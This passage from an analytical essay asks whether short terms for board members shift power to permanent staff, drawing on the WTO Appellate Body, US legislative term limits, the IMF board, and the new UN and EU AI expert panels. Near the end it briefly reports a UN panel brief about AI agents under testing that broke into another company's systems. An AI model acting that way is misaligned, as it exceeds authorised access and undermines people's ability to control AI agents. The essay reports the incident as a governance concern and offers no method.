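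But the judges choose one of themselves, called the rapporteur, to take responsibility for each case. The rapporteur usually instructs the staff on the important questions and approves the draft before the other judges see it. On the device board, the equivalent would be one member working on the pump file with the engineer from the day it arrived. González Domínguez, a staff attorney at the court, still concludes that full-time judges would strengthen its legitimacy.

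The two large European courts most resemble the WTO. Permanent lawyers have an important role at the European Court of Human Rights, and at the Court of Justice of the European Union each judge has legal assistants and can dismiss them. Both courts handle so many cases, in the thousands, that any group of judges would have to delegate. Their judges have fixed pay and longer terms than Appellate Body members had, and staff play no part in appointing the judges.

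Not everyone agrees that the WTO stands out. Tommaso Soave and Guy Fiti Sinclair, in essays summarised by Thomas, see its staff as one example of a general rise of secretariats. Olabisi Akinkugbe and Morris Odeh point out that Pauwelyn and Pelc compared the WTO only with courts in the Global North. They describe staff at the African Court of Human and Peoples' Rights as working with individual judges, who keep overall control. These comparisons rest on rules and on descriptions by people who know the courts, so they show which staff are well placed to influence judges but not how often judges give way.

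### The collapse of the Appellate Body

The United States complained for years that the Appellate Body treated its old rulings as binding precedent, decided questions it did not need to decide and missed its 90-day deadline. The United States blocked new appointments until too few members remained to hear appeals. In December 2019, in the body's last days, its chair publicly called on the staff director, who had held the post since 2006, to resign. The chair accused him of guiding members "toward rulings that coincide with his views". No one removed him while the body still functioned. Afterwards the WTO dismantled the secretariat and put him in charge of a new division for knowledge management.

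Pauwelyn and Pelc think the staff contributed to the Appellate Body's collapse. They argue that lawyers who had worked on earlier rulings had reason to cite them, and to care more about keeping the law consistent than about the dispute at hand. The lawyers also had reason to discourage dissents, which appeared in fewer than one in ten Appellate Body reports. In their view, seeking wording that everyone could sign made reports longer and slower, and drew them into side questions. Graham, the American member, made a similar argument when he left in 2020. He said that precedent made knowledge of past rulings more important than fresh thinking, which gave power to the staff because they knew those rulings best.

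These links are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly that the staff's habits match the American complaints. Those habits also have other sources. Marceau and Venkataraman mention that litigation grew more complex and that governments themselves increasingly used legal and technical experts, and Kuijper considered consistency and thorough reasoning part of an international civil servant's duty. Members could have wanted the same things without prompting from the staff. The chair's accusation against the director was also not the general view of him. Paul Blustein, whose account Pauwelyn and Pelc quote, reported that people mostly attributed the director's arguments to a passion for consistent rulings, not to a political agenda. Another departing member, Peter Van den Bossche, called him and his staff the most accomplished professionals he had ever worked with.

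The United States never formally singled out the staff for criticism. According to Thomas, its campaign against the Appellate Body can be read as either a justified objection to a body that had exceeded its mandate or the reaction of a powerful country that had lost control of a system it expected to dominate. On the second reading, a weaker staff would have saved the Appellate Body only if its members had then ruled more often for the United States, and nobody has shown that they would have.

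The Appellate Body still could not hear appeals in 2022, when the two studies appeared. By then some fifty governments had agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead. In their agreement they ask the arbitrators to keep decisions consistent, so these governments, at least, did not see the staff's main concern, consistency, as a fault.

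## Whether rotation itself shifts power to staff

Members of the WTO's Appellate Body relied on their staff more over time, but turnover was only one possible reason. Attributing the change to rotation would require evidence that shortening members' terms, with nothing else changed, makes a board's decisions follow the staff's preferences more often.

### What else could explain staff control

Part-time membership may be enough to shift power to staff, even without rotation. The part-time outside members of the Reserve Bank of Australia's old board could be reappointed without limit, yet the board followed the executive's recommendations for at least a decade.

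Poor selection may also explain staff influence. If the health minister fills the device board with people who have no interest in pumps, a ten-year term will not make them study the file. Selection can also create a false link between short terms and strong staff. A minister who dislikes troublesome boards may choose both short terms and docile members. Staff would then have the most influence on the boards with the shortest terms, even if term length had no effect.

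Or the work may be so technical that no layperson ever masters it, in which case staff would get their way on boards with long terms too.

Finally, members may lose power to somebody other than the staff. If constant turnover makes the device board timid, the minister may start telling it what to approve, or the pump makers may find it easier to satisfy. The members would say they had lost influence, and a researcher who asked them only about that might wrongly conclude that the engineer had gained it.

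The most useful evidence would come from comparing full-time members who were chosen in the same way for the same work, but with some required to leave sooner than others. American state legislatures come fairly close.

### Term limits in American states

Between 1990 and 1994, twenty-one states limited how long state legislators could serve, mostly through ballot initiatives. Niemi and Rulison (2011), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability*, reviewed the research that followed. Legislatures or courts undid the limits in six states, so fifteen still had them in 2011. The limits ranged from six to twelve years, and nine of the fifteen states let members return after a break.

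Unlike the device board's members, legislators are elected, write laws, and in the larger states work full-time. But they also oversee government agencies and work beside a large staff, with about 35,000 employees for 7,382 legislators nationwide.

Term limits reversed a long decline in turnover. In the 1930s more than half the members of an average legislature were new after each election, but by the 1980s fewer than a quarter were. With limits in force, newcomers made up 60 per cent of Michigan's lower house in 1998 and 84 per cent of its upper house a few years later.

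Members under term limits knew less about both the issues and the legislature's procedures, most likely because they had less time to learn. Poor selection explains little of the gap. The newcomers had held elected office at least as often as new members elsewhere, although supporters of term limits had hoped that ordinary citizens would replace career politicians. In California, the share of legislators with experience in local government rose from 52 to 64 per cent, according to Robinson's *Shifting Power in Sacramento* (2011).

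States did not adopt term limits at random, which weakens the comparison. Legislators rarely vote to limit their own terms, so the limits spread mainly in states where voters could put them on the ballot. Whether a state allows ballot initiatives probably has little to do with how strong its legislative staff were beforehand, but states that allow them may differ from the others in ways that affect the governor or the parties.

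### Governors, agencies and lobbyists

In *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) analysed their 2002 survey of legislators in all fifty states. They concluded that term limits gave governors and the bureaucracy more power over legislation, and weakened majority party leaders and committee chairs.

The survey recorded what legislators believed about power at one point. Wikisum's *Term limits in the state legislatures*, a set of anonymous student notes on an earlier version of the paper, gives the response rate as 40 per cent and makes two good objections. Some states may have adopted limits partly because they had strong governors, and the campaigns for limits may have changed how legislators described their work. Other researchers partly met the first objection by asking lobbyists, reporters and officials how their legislature had changed over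 ten years. According to Niemi and Rulison, these observers also credited governors and civil servants with more influence in states with limits. But the observers had heard the same campaigns as legislators, so the second objection applies to them too.

Studies of budgets rely less on opinion. In *Adapting to Term Limits*, Cain and Kousser used interviews, bill histories, votes and budget figures from California, and concluded that term limits had eroded the legislature's capacities. Kousser and John Straayer studied budget records in several states and found "a significant erosion of legislative independence", as quoted by Niemi and Rulison.

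Impatience may be part of the cause. According to Wikisum's *Term limits and the dismantling of state legislative professionalism*, student notes on a book by Thad Kousser, the governor has an advantage in budget disputes because legislators who must leave soon are less willing to drag them out, and inexperienced ones can't judge how long the governor will hold out.

A member's impatience could also help staff, even if she knows the file perfectly. Suppose the device board's engineer needs two months to redraft an alarm standard. A member with two years left can send the draft back and wait, but a member at her last meeting must vote on the current draft or leave the question to her successor. On a board with staggered terms, about 6 per cent of members are in their last two months at any time if terms last three years, and about 17 per cent if they last one year. So this effect is small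 unless terms are very short or a redraft takes a very long time.

Agencies gained power because their officials stayed while legislators left. Niemi and Rulison report that legislatures with term limits oversaw agencies less, largely because members lacked experience. Rotation therefore seems to have shifted power to the people legislators were supposed to supervise, which is closer to regulatory capture than to staff capture.

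The limits had mixed effects on lobbyists. New members needed lobbyists more for information but also distrusted them more, and the limits broke up lobbyists' long friendships with powerful veterans. Lobbyists had to work harder to make their case. Supporters of rotation want roughly this result, and a device board might see the same benefit if a pump maker had to win over new members every three years.

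Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that legislatures with term limits passed different laws, or better or worse ones. In California, bills became broader and more complex, which surprised people who expected amateurs to write simple ones. Niemi and Rulison suggest that members may have relied more on staff to draft them. This is a guess, but it fits what the staff said.

### Legislative staff

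Much less research covers the staff who work for legislators. Carey, Niemi and Powell surveyed nearly 3,000 legislators as the first term limits were coming into force, and concluded that power was moving towards governors and "possibly legislative staffers". The student notes on the later survey deserve little weight. They seem to report no difference for staff between states with and without limits, but the sentence is garbled and also contradicts the published abstract's finding that bureaucrats gained power.

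Robinson studied staff in California, where voters passed Proposition 140 in 1990. The measure limited members to three two-year terms in the Assembly and two four-year terms in the Senate, with no return to the same office afterwards. She interviewed 18 senior staff, 17 of whom had worked there since before 1996, when the limits first forced members out. She also received 23 replies to an online survey and compared California's staff records with those of Illinois, which has a similarly professional legislature but no term limits.

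Ten of the 18 said they now spent more time teaching members. One of them, a long-serving aide to the Assembly's Democratic leadership, said he used to give the Speaker only analysis, because the Speaker knew where he wanted to go. Now he nearly always added a recommendation, and members usually took it. A Senate committee consultant recalled that during a meeting in 1993, when veterans had already begun to leave early for other jobs, an Assembly member took him out of the room and demanded to know how to vote, saying "We don't know enough anymore!" Another consultant said that in 2009 California was the only state to send staff instead of legislators to a national conference.

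These accounts describe a transfer of real authority, but none shows capture. The member who asked how to vote knew what he was handing over, so his case is closer to delegation. Members who usually accept a recommendation might have reached the same view with more time. The witnesses were also judging their own importance. Robinson contacted the best-paid staff first, interviewed no legislators, and let her interviewees pass the survey on to colleagues. In the survey, 71 per cent of staff rated their own expertise as high or very high, while 60 per cent rated the expertise of the members they advised as moderate or lower.

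Two of the effects staff described are harder to explain without rotation. First, some staff felt they could wait for a difficult legislator's term to run out. Second, staff did much of the teaching of new members once term limits had removed the older colleagues who used to teach them and keep their confidence in check. On the device board, a new member who doubts the engineer's account of an old case can ask someone who voted on it, as long as one of those members is still on the board.

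But new members did not always defer to staff. One chief of staff complained of "memberitis", his word for newcomers' belief that they know everything. Some legislators resented needing help, which Robinson thought reduced the staff's power. One Assembly committee staffer said that members spent their first two years learning the work, the next two listening to the committee's specialists, and the last two thinking about their next job. If that is typical, staff had more influence over members with some experience than over the newest ones. By 2009 most offices also had a chief of staff, which had been rare before the 1990s, so members had their own political adviser who might disagree with the committee's experts.

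### Did the staff start rotating too?

Much of California's legislative staff became less permanent after term limits, since an aide who works for one legislator may lose her job when he leaves. A senior member of the Assembly's support staff told Robinson that turnover had been below 10 per cent before term limits. It was still that low in some support and leadership offices but had risen to between 30 and 35 per cent in members' own offices.

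If these are yearly rates and everyone is equally likely to leave, 53 per cent of the staff are still there after six years in an office with 10 per cent turnover, but only 9 per cent in an office with 33 per cent turnover. At the higher rate, an Assembly member who served the full six years would have outlasted nearly everyone who was in the office when she arrived. Less knowledge was probably lost than this suggests, because many aides moved to another office in the same building.

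Robinson's records show a mixed picture:

| Staff with more than five years' service | 1990 | Around 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate | 58% | 41% |
| California Assembly | Slightly lower than in 2009 | 35% |
| Illinois Senate | Not available | 39% |
| Illinois House | Not available | 43% |

The California Senate lost many experienced staff, and the share of staff in their first year rose from 11 to 22.5 per cent. But without earlier figures for Illinois, nobody can tell how much of this would have happened anyway. Robinson mentions that many baby-boomer staff were retiring. By 2009 the Senate's staff were about as experienced as their counterparts in Illinois, where no term limit had forced a legislator out.

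Besides limiting terms, Proposition 140 ordered a 40 per cent cut in the legislature's budget, as The Christian Science Monitor's *California's Term Limits* reported. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives members nonpartisan advice, shrank from 98 people in 1990 to 43 in 1992, four years before the limits forced anyone out. PPIC, a Californian research institute, likewise dates the sharpest drop to the period just after the vote. The Assembly mostly dismissed its expensive senior policy staff and hired cheaper beginners, while the Senate kept its senior people. California is therefore poor evidence of what happens when a legislature rotates its members without changing its staff.

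Robinson also used pay to measure how much a legislature valued its staff. Between 2006 and 2009, the average salary rose by about 14 per cent in the California Senate and fell by about 1 per cent in the Illinois House. The difference is weak evidence about term limits, even though it would fit a growing need for experienced aides. Both years fall at least a decade after the limits took effect, and Robinson had to compare one state's upper house with the other's lower house.

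She concluded that term limits had made staff "potentially more powerful, but less competent". The losses may have concentrated power among those who stayed. One Assembly chief of staff worried that a handful of staffers could hold a lot of power while leaders came and went too fast to remove them. The same could happen in the device board's small office, where the departure of two engineers might leave a third as the only person who remembers why the board approved its early alarms.

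Other states may have reacted differently. Niemi and Rulison report that legislators under term limits tended to hire more experienced staff, whereas the California Senate's staff became less experienced. Robinson also thought that nonpartisan staff had begun to give more policy advice, disagreeing with a chapter by Brian Weberg and Karl Kurtz in *Institutional Change in American Politics*, edited by Kurtz, Cain and Niemi.

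Bernard Grofman, a political scientist who endorsed that book, summarised it as finding the largest effects in the legislatures that were already the most professional, meaning those with high pay, long sessions and many staff. This makes sense if rotation works by removing members before they become experts, since members who are poorly paid and meet for a few weeks a year have less expertise to lose. Kousser, in *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, likewise describes professional legislatures and term limits as having opposite effects.

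### The IMF's Executive Board

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and reviews the economies of all its members. In 2008 its Executive Board had 24 directors, who represented 185 countries and oversaw about 2,600 staff. The directors worked full-time at the Fund's headquarters and had their own advisers, so part-time service or a lack of advisers can't explain any weakness in their oversight. But they didn't stay long, because governments elected most of them for two years at a time and many groups of countries that shared a director had agreed to rotate the seat.

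The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2008 evaluation of the Fund's governance found that board directors served a median of 23 months between 1990 and 2007. Board members said a new director needed six months to a year to become fully effective, or about a quarter to a half of the median tenure. Over a six-year tenure, the same learning period would take up 8 to 17 per cent. However, many directors had first served as an Alternate, the director's deputy, so some arrived knowing the work. Including those years, the median rises to 40 months.

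Martinez-Diaz (2008), in *Executive Boards in International Organizations*, a background paper for the evaluation, argued that by the time directors acquired expertise, they had little time left to use it. He thought the board depended on two or three long-serving members for its institutional memory. When a Brazilian director retired in 1998 after 32 years, the average time in office dropped from 47 to 26 months. On a board of 24, his departure alone accounts for 16 months of that drop.

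The board's oversight was weak. The Managing Director runs the staff and also chairs the board, which is supposed to supervise him. In the evaluation's survey, 80 per cent of board members thought the board did too little to assess the performance of Management (the Managing Director and his deputies), and three quarters thought it did too little to hold Management to account. Any director could formally put an item on the agenda, but many said this was hard in practice and that Management set the agenda. The chair, helped by the board's Secretary, wrote the summaries that told staff what the board had decided. More than four fifths of board members found these summaries vague or contradictory at least sometimes.

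Short terms probably did not cause all of this. The board had no formal procedure for reviewing the Managing Director, no standards to judge him by and no means of rewarding or punishing him. In practice, a few governments chose him. A board member with twenty years' experience would have faced the same obstacles. The evaluators also thought that 24 people were too many to run an organisation, and that the board was too constantly involved in daily business to have enough time for supervision.

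Martinez-Diaz's comparison of six international lenders supports the same conclusion. Elected directors served two-year terms at the IMF, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, and three-year terms at the African, Inter-American and European development banks. All six let their chief executive chair the board, and none set performance standards for him. The extra year evidently did not lead boards to adopt such standards. This is weak evidence, though, because the regional banks had copied much of their design from the older institutions, and a year may be too small a difference to matter.

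Even full-time directors usually missed the board's discussions of a country's economy. On average only four of the 24 attended, and their deputies or advisers filled the other seats. Directors increasingly sent written statements in advance, more than 4,000 a year, and many complained that these often repeated the staff's report. Only 20 per cent of board members and 15 per cent of staff thought the board added significant value to these reviews, and 40 per cent of staff thought it added nothing or made them worse.

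Martinez-Diaz argued that high turnover made directors depend more on staff and Management, but also on instructions from their governments. Officials at home could read the same documents at the same time and tell the director what to say, which is an advantage for a government that wants to control its director. The device board's members have no ministry to advise them, so they have fewer sources of help when they lack knowledge.

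Some board members told the evaluators that longer terms made directors more independent of Management up to a point, but that directors who stayed very long could come to share the views of Management and staff. If so, lengthening terms would first reduce staff influence and later increase it. The evaluators did not say how long a term would have to be for this to happen. Among board members, 46 per cent called the turnover about right and 43 per cent called it excessive. Two thirds of staff thought it was about right or too low, which is consistent with turnover helping them, but also with their having seen directors stay too long.

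Ten years later, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *2018 IEO Dialogue* (2018) reported that reforms had made the board more efficient and given it more scope to advise on strategy.

### Where rotation is likely to strengthen staff

Frequent rotation probably reduces members' influence. Several kinds of study in the American states support this, and the IMF's directors described how it happens. It is much less certain that staff gain the influence that members lose. No study of the state legislatures or the IMF compared decisions with what better-informed members would have chosen.

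Staff stand to gain most from rotation where their jobs don't depend on any one member. The device board's engineer stays when members leave, as do the people in California's support offices, but a legislator's personal aide does not. If each member of the device board hired an assistant for her own term, the assistants would take their knowledge with them when they left, just as the members do. They would be less able than permanent assistants to match the engineer's knowledge of the board's past work.

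The effect of rotation also depends on how quickly members can learn the work. The IMF's six months to a year of full-time learning is roughly 110 to 220 working days. A member of the device board, working 20 days a year, would need five and a half to eleven years to put in that much time. Extending her term from three years to six would leave her still learning for most or all of it. Extending an IMF director's term from two years to four would add at least two years of effective service. So rotation does the most damage on boards whose members work full-time, and on a part-time board the shortage of days may hide its effect almost completely.

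Whether staff gain power also depends on who else is close enough to benefit. When legislators became weaker, governors already had a veto, a budget office and a public platform. The IMF's directors had finance ministries that could fill the gap. A technical board with a distant minister has no comparable outside power, which leaves the staff and the party being overseen. Power probably moves to the engineer if she can check the company's numbers, but if she depends on the company for data, some of it may move through her to the company.

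Proposition 28 later changed California's term limits, which makes it possible to test the claim in reverse. PPIC found that turnover in the Assembly fell from 50 per cent in the 2012 election to 8 per cent in 2018. The average member would start the next session with almost five years in the legislature. If rotation had strengthened the staff, these more experienced members should have voted against their committee staff's recommendations more often. Comparing the written recommendations with the voting records from both periods could show whether they did.

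## How AI oversight bodies divide work between members and staff

Two public panels of AI experts began work in 2026, one at the United Nations and one in the European Union. Their members serve short terms alongside other jobs, and a larger organisation supplies each panel's secretariat. The UN panel writes reports for governments, and the EU panel advises the officials who enforce the EU's AI law. Unlike the device board, neither panel licenses products, so staff capture would affect what the panels write.

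Six questions help to show how exposed each panel is:

| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission |
| For how long? | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| For how many paid days? | None, since membership is unpaid | Part-time, with pay for contributions |
| Who employs the staff? | Several UN bodies | The Commission |
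| Who sets the agenda? | The members, apart from the annual report that the Assembly requires | The AI Office and national authorities send requests, and members can raise alerts |
| Who drafts? | The members, with three drafting staff | Experts, on the tasks they receive |

Based on these answers, the UN panel looks very vulnerable to staff capture, because unpaid members usually have little time to spare. Judging by its first report, though, the panel's members seem to have found the time.

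### Who chose the UN panel's members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Once a year they must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policies, and they can publish shorter briefs when they think it necessary. Their mandate excludes military uses.

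More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applicants, the Inquirer reports: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU); UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation; and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which handles digital policy for the Secretary-General. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 names for the 40 seats, so the Assembly had no extra candidates to choose from.

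The same three bodies supply staff to the panel's secretariat, which the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. The three bodies could therefore have screened out likely critics, as a head of staff who writes a shortlist can, but there is no sign that they did. The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, but its stated fear was that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. The members also elected co-chairs whom an official would find hard to manage: Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

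The resolution also bars UN employees from membership, so nobody on the secretariat can hold a seat. The Governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, by contrast, sat on the board while running the staff who served it.

### How much time the members had

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as "a non-remunerated position". But most members had two or three meetings a week, Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The panel held more than 60 online meetings in about three months, plus a three-day meeting in person, according to its first report, published that July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

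If an average member attended 30 online meetings of 90 minutes each, they would have spent 45 hours, or just under six working days, in those meetings. The three days in person bring the total to nearly nine. Forty such members would have spent about 345 working days in meetings, not counting time spent reading studies or writing. The secretariat had three people for editing and drafting, who would have worked about 195 days in total if each had worked full-time for three months. On these assumptions, the members as a group spent more time on the report than its drafting staff did.

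The report was also a manageable job. Its main text is 36 pages long, less than a page per member, and cites 386 works. Unlike the device board's members, who work from 3,000-page files, the UN panel's members work from mostly public research, and some of them wrote some of that research. They probably know more about the science of AI than their staff do.

No single member knows all of it, though. The panel includes specialists in machine learning, medicine, law and journalism, who divided the work among seven groups averaging five to six members each. A human rights lawyer has to trust somebody on the technical chapter, but she can ask a computer scientist on the panel and so depend more on a colleague than on the staff. The part-time members of a small board often can't do that.

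The UN panel's unpaid members may not keep doing most of their own drafting for three years. Members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body also did most of theirs at first, but later handed it to the staff. The UN panel wrote its first report under an unusually tight deadline, when governments were paying attention and members were enthusiastic about the new body. How they worked then is weak evidence of how they will work by the third report.

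### Who wrote the UN panel's first report

Governments required candidates to commit to drafting and reviewing as well as attending meetings. Bengio described to the Assembly how the members divided this work. They chose which of the seven working groups to join, and a volunteer in each group kept the drafts on schedule. All members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. When they met in Madrid in April, they added an editorial group to handle urgent decisions about the text. It included at least one volunteer from each working group and met every week, and any member could join.

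Ressa told the same meeting, "Our drafting is collective." She said any member could challenge the wording, add evidence or put on record that they couldn't support a passage. The co-chairs had a reason to stress the members' role, since they were speaking to governments that cared about the panel's independence. But the account is specific, and 38 colleagues could have contradicted it.

The report also names the staff, which WTO panels stopped doing years ago. It lists 21 people in the secretariat, including nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments. These rapporteurs are staff, unlike those at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. A rapporteur usually records what a group discussed and reports it to others. If these nine did that, they had some influence over what each group later remembered agreeing to, as the secretary who writes a board's minutes does.

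The three people listed under "Editing and Drafting Support" come from the United Nations University, the UN's research institution. They answer to the panel on substance and language, and to the university on administrative matters. As part of the secretariat, they must also meet its deadlines and share their work. The World Bank's Inspection Panel and its secretary divided supervision similarly in 2022. The arrangement stops the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies from telling a drafter what to say about topics such as the control of AI agents. But the office can still see the drafts, and a drafter whose contract is about to end will care about her standing at the university and perhaps at other UN bodies.

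The drafting staff probably have the most influence when members disagree. Ressa said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings took the most negotiation. Suppose half of a working group wants to call a harm likely and the other half wants to call it possible. If a staff member suggests "may" and everyone accepts it because they need to move on, that staff member has affected the report without arguing for either side.

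The panel writes in its summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". An outsider can't tell whether "may" came from a member, the editorial group or one of the three drafters. But all 40 members could see the sentence before publication, and several have argued in public about this risk. They are much more likely to notice a weakened verb than a device board is to notice a missing remark about low batteries.

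Researchers could try Pauwelyn and Pelc's authorship test on this report. They have the drafters' names, and most members have published enough to provide writing samples. The result would be hard to interpret, because 40 people edited the 36 pages and as many as five may have worked on a single sentence. Drafts showing who made each change and when would be better evidence.

### How the secretariat could gain influence

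The UN staff's main advantage over the AI panel's members is their knowledge of the UN. Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the founding resolution doesn't explain how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. A plenary of governments decides such rules at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the AI panel has to write its own, and most of its members don't know the UN's politics and procedures.

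Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries when governments created the panel. He reports that UN agencies compete for mandates and money, and sometimes give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. In an imaginary case, the panel's members want to consult critics of a UN agency's AI programme. A staff member from that agency tells them outside consultations need approval from New York, which will take four months. She is wrong, because the resolution allows informal consultation with outside experts, but nobody in the meeting knows the resolution well enough to say so. The members drop the idea and later believe they decided against it themselves.

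According to Oweke, governments wanted to prevent this by limiting the UN to administrative and logistical support. They also did not want to put the secretariat under the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on a working group of many UN agencies. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies. The UN says the secretariat provides logistical and administrative support, plus "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". It adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

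This role is wider than the one Oweke describes, but it doesn't clearly breach what governments agreed. The resolution asks the Secretary-General only for "appropriate Secretariat support", and Oweke himself calls it vague. Members have to request substantive help, so it looks like delegation as long as they can do without it. They could, for instance, write the whole text themselves instead of using the three drafters, but they would find it much harder to do without the people who organise the meetings.

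The secretariat also raises money for the panel, and two of its members work on fundraising and logistics. The resolution directs the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and encourages others to contribute. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain contributed, as did the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, and the secretariat writes that the panel could not have done its job without them. Bengio called the Madrid meeting crucial and asked governments to pay for more like it. If the money for the next one doesn't arrive, the members will lose the setting in which they say they worked best together, and more of the coordination may fall to the staff, even if nobody intends it.

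In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask for a clear firewall between the panel's science and its secretariat, because the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies has policy aims of its own. They also want to know how much each donor gave and on what conditions. They say the lack of detail about funding "is not evidence of capture". Dignum sat on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes partly from someone who wanted the panel to exist.

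### Other influences on the UN panel

Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel more for hiding disagreement. Ressa had told the Assembly that a member's dissent "stays visible". In the published report, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" and explain that nobody has to endorse every point, but they don't identify the points that divided them. Members may have seen the dissent while drafting, but governments can't use it if it doesn't reach them.

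The critics also question why the report focuses so heavily on the most advanced AI systems and on catastrophic risk. This emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, and Tucker and colleagues want to know how the panel ranked its topics. If they are right, a few members had more influence than the others, which is a different problem from staff capture. A firewall around the secretariat would not solve that problem, and might make it worse if neutral drafters were helping less prominent members get their points into the text.

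AI companies can influence the panel in two other ways. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The panel also summarises existing research, so it depends on what researchers have studied, and industry largely funds the field. Tucker and colleagues note that the report warns about developers testing their own systems, yet relies on developers and people close to them for evidence of what AI can do. As with the pump maker's file, more independent staff would not help much without independent data.

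Governments have less influence over the UN panel than over the IPCC, whose summary for policymakers they approve line by line. Oweke's account of the negotiations suggests this was deliberate, since developing countries wanted a modest role for governments and richer countries firmly opposed any channel for political influence. The IPCC takes six to seven years over each round of reports, partly because of government review, while the UN panel has one year. The UN panel is faster and more independent of governments, but fewer outsiders check its text before publication, so a slanted paragraph is more likely to survive.

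### A brief at short notice

On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" in time for the week when world leaders met in New York. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents.

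The brief shows that the members can take up a new subject within months and reach conclusions that AI companies will dislike, but not who drafted those conclusions. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. A tight timetable also usually favours whoever can start writing at once. Because the subject is so close to Bengio's own research, that person may well have been a member.

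Most people will have read the press release and not the brief. One of the release's most striking lines is that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The secretariat has three communications staff, and on many boards the press office writes such lines and a busy chair approves them. The release prints one sentence of a panel member's quotation twice, so whoever checked it was probably in a hurry. The members' weeks of argument over a verb in July could have little effect if ministers remember a summary written in an afternoon instead of the brief.

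### What happens in 2029

All 40 terms began on 12 February 2026 and end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The resolution mentions neither reappointment nor staggered terms like those on the device board. If the Assembly replaces everyone at once, no member will remember how the panel settled a dispute or why it dropped a topic.

New members might also have to publish quickly. The panel presented its first report in July 2026, and its second is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. If later reports follow the same calendar, members who start in February 2029 will have three to five months to produce one. The first members had about as long, but they and a new secretariat were developing the procedure together. Their successors would join staff who may have helped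 complete three reports, have the old drafts and templates, and know which outside experts respond to requests.

Rotation would give the staff the most influence at this point, but the Assembly could avoid that by reappointing some members or having new ones start before the old ones leave. Governments can discuss this in 2027, when they review the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the panel, and may decide whether and how the panel continues. The staff may turn over too, since much of the secretariat is on loan from other UN bodies. If the three drafters are gone by 2029, as they could be, neither members nor staff would remember much of the panel's earlier work.

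### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act regulates, among other things, general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for these models. On 1 June 2026 the Commission announced that it had appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

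The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on how to classify and test models, and on the risks they pose. If its members believe that a model creates a systemic risk, meaning a danger on a very large scale, they can also send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, without being asked. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts these alerts among the panel's main contributions to enforcement.

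The members are well protected from the companies. They can't work for a provider of such models or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. They are much less independent of the Commission, which appoints them, decides how many experts serve each term and can renew their two-year appointments. CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel* reports that the Commission also pays them for their contributions. The members do elect their own chair and vice-chair, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing regulation on establishment of a scientific panel*.

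The Commission also supplies the panel's staff. Springlex's *Article 6 Secretariat* (2025) quotes the panel's founding regulation, under which the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, jointly provide the secretariat. The AI Office therefore helps prepare the advice it receives from the panel.

This makes sense because the AI Office knows which questions it needs answered, has confidential information about the models, and would have to read the advice anyway. The experts' advice also isn't binding, so officials can ignore what they dislike and gain little formal power by shaping it first.

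The AI Office's staff could also gain support for their decisions by capturing the panel of 60 independent scientists, even though nobody has to follow its advice, because that advice is more persuasive than an official's own opinion. Suppose the office wants to treat a company's new model as low-risk and expects criticism. If its staff frame the question narrowly, the experts may answer it honestly, and the office can then announce that independent scientists support its decision. The experts would have understood the question they answered, but outsiders would believe they had examined the whole model.

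### Where the EU secretariat could influence advice

The regulation gives the secretariat several tasks that look clerical but could matter, such as handling requests from market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with the law. Suppose one of these authorities doubts a model that the AI Office has already examined and found acceptable. Its request for expert help goes to a secretariat that the AI Office helps to run. The staff can pass the request on the same day or delay it by repeatedly asking for clarification. The panel's members would not know about a request they never received, but the national authority would know it was still waiting and could complain.

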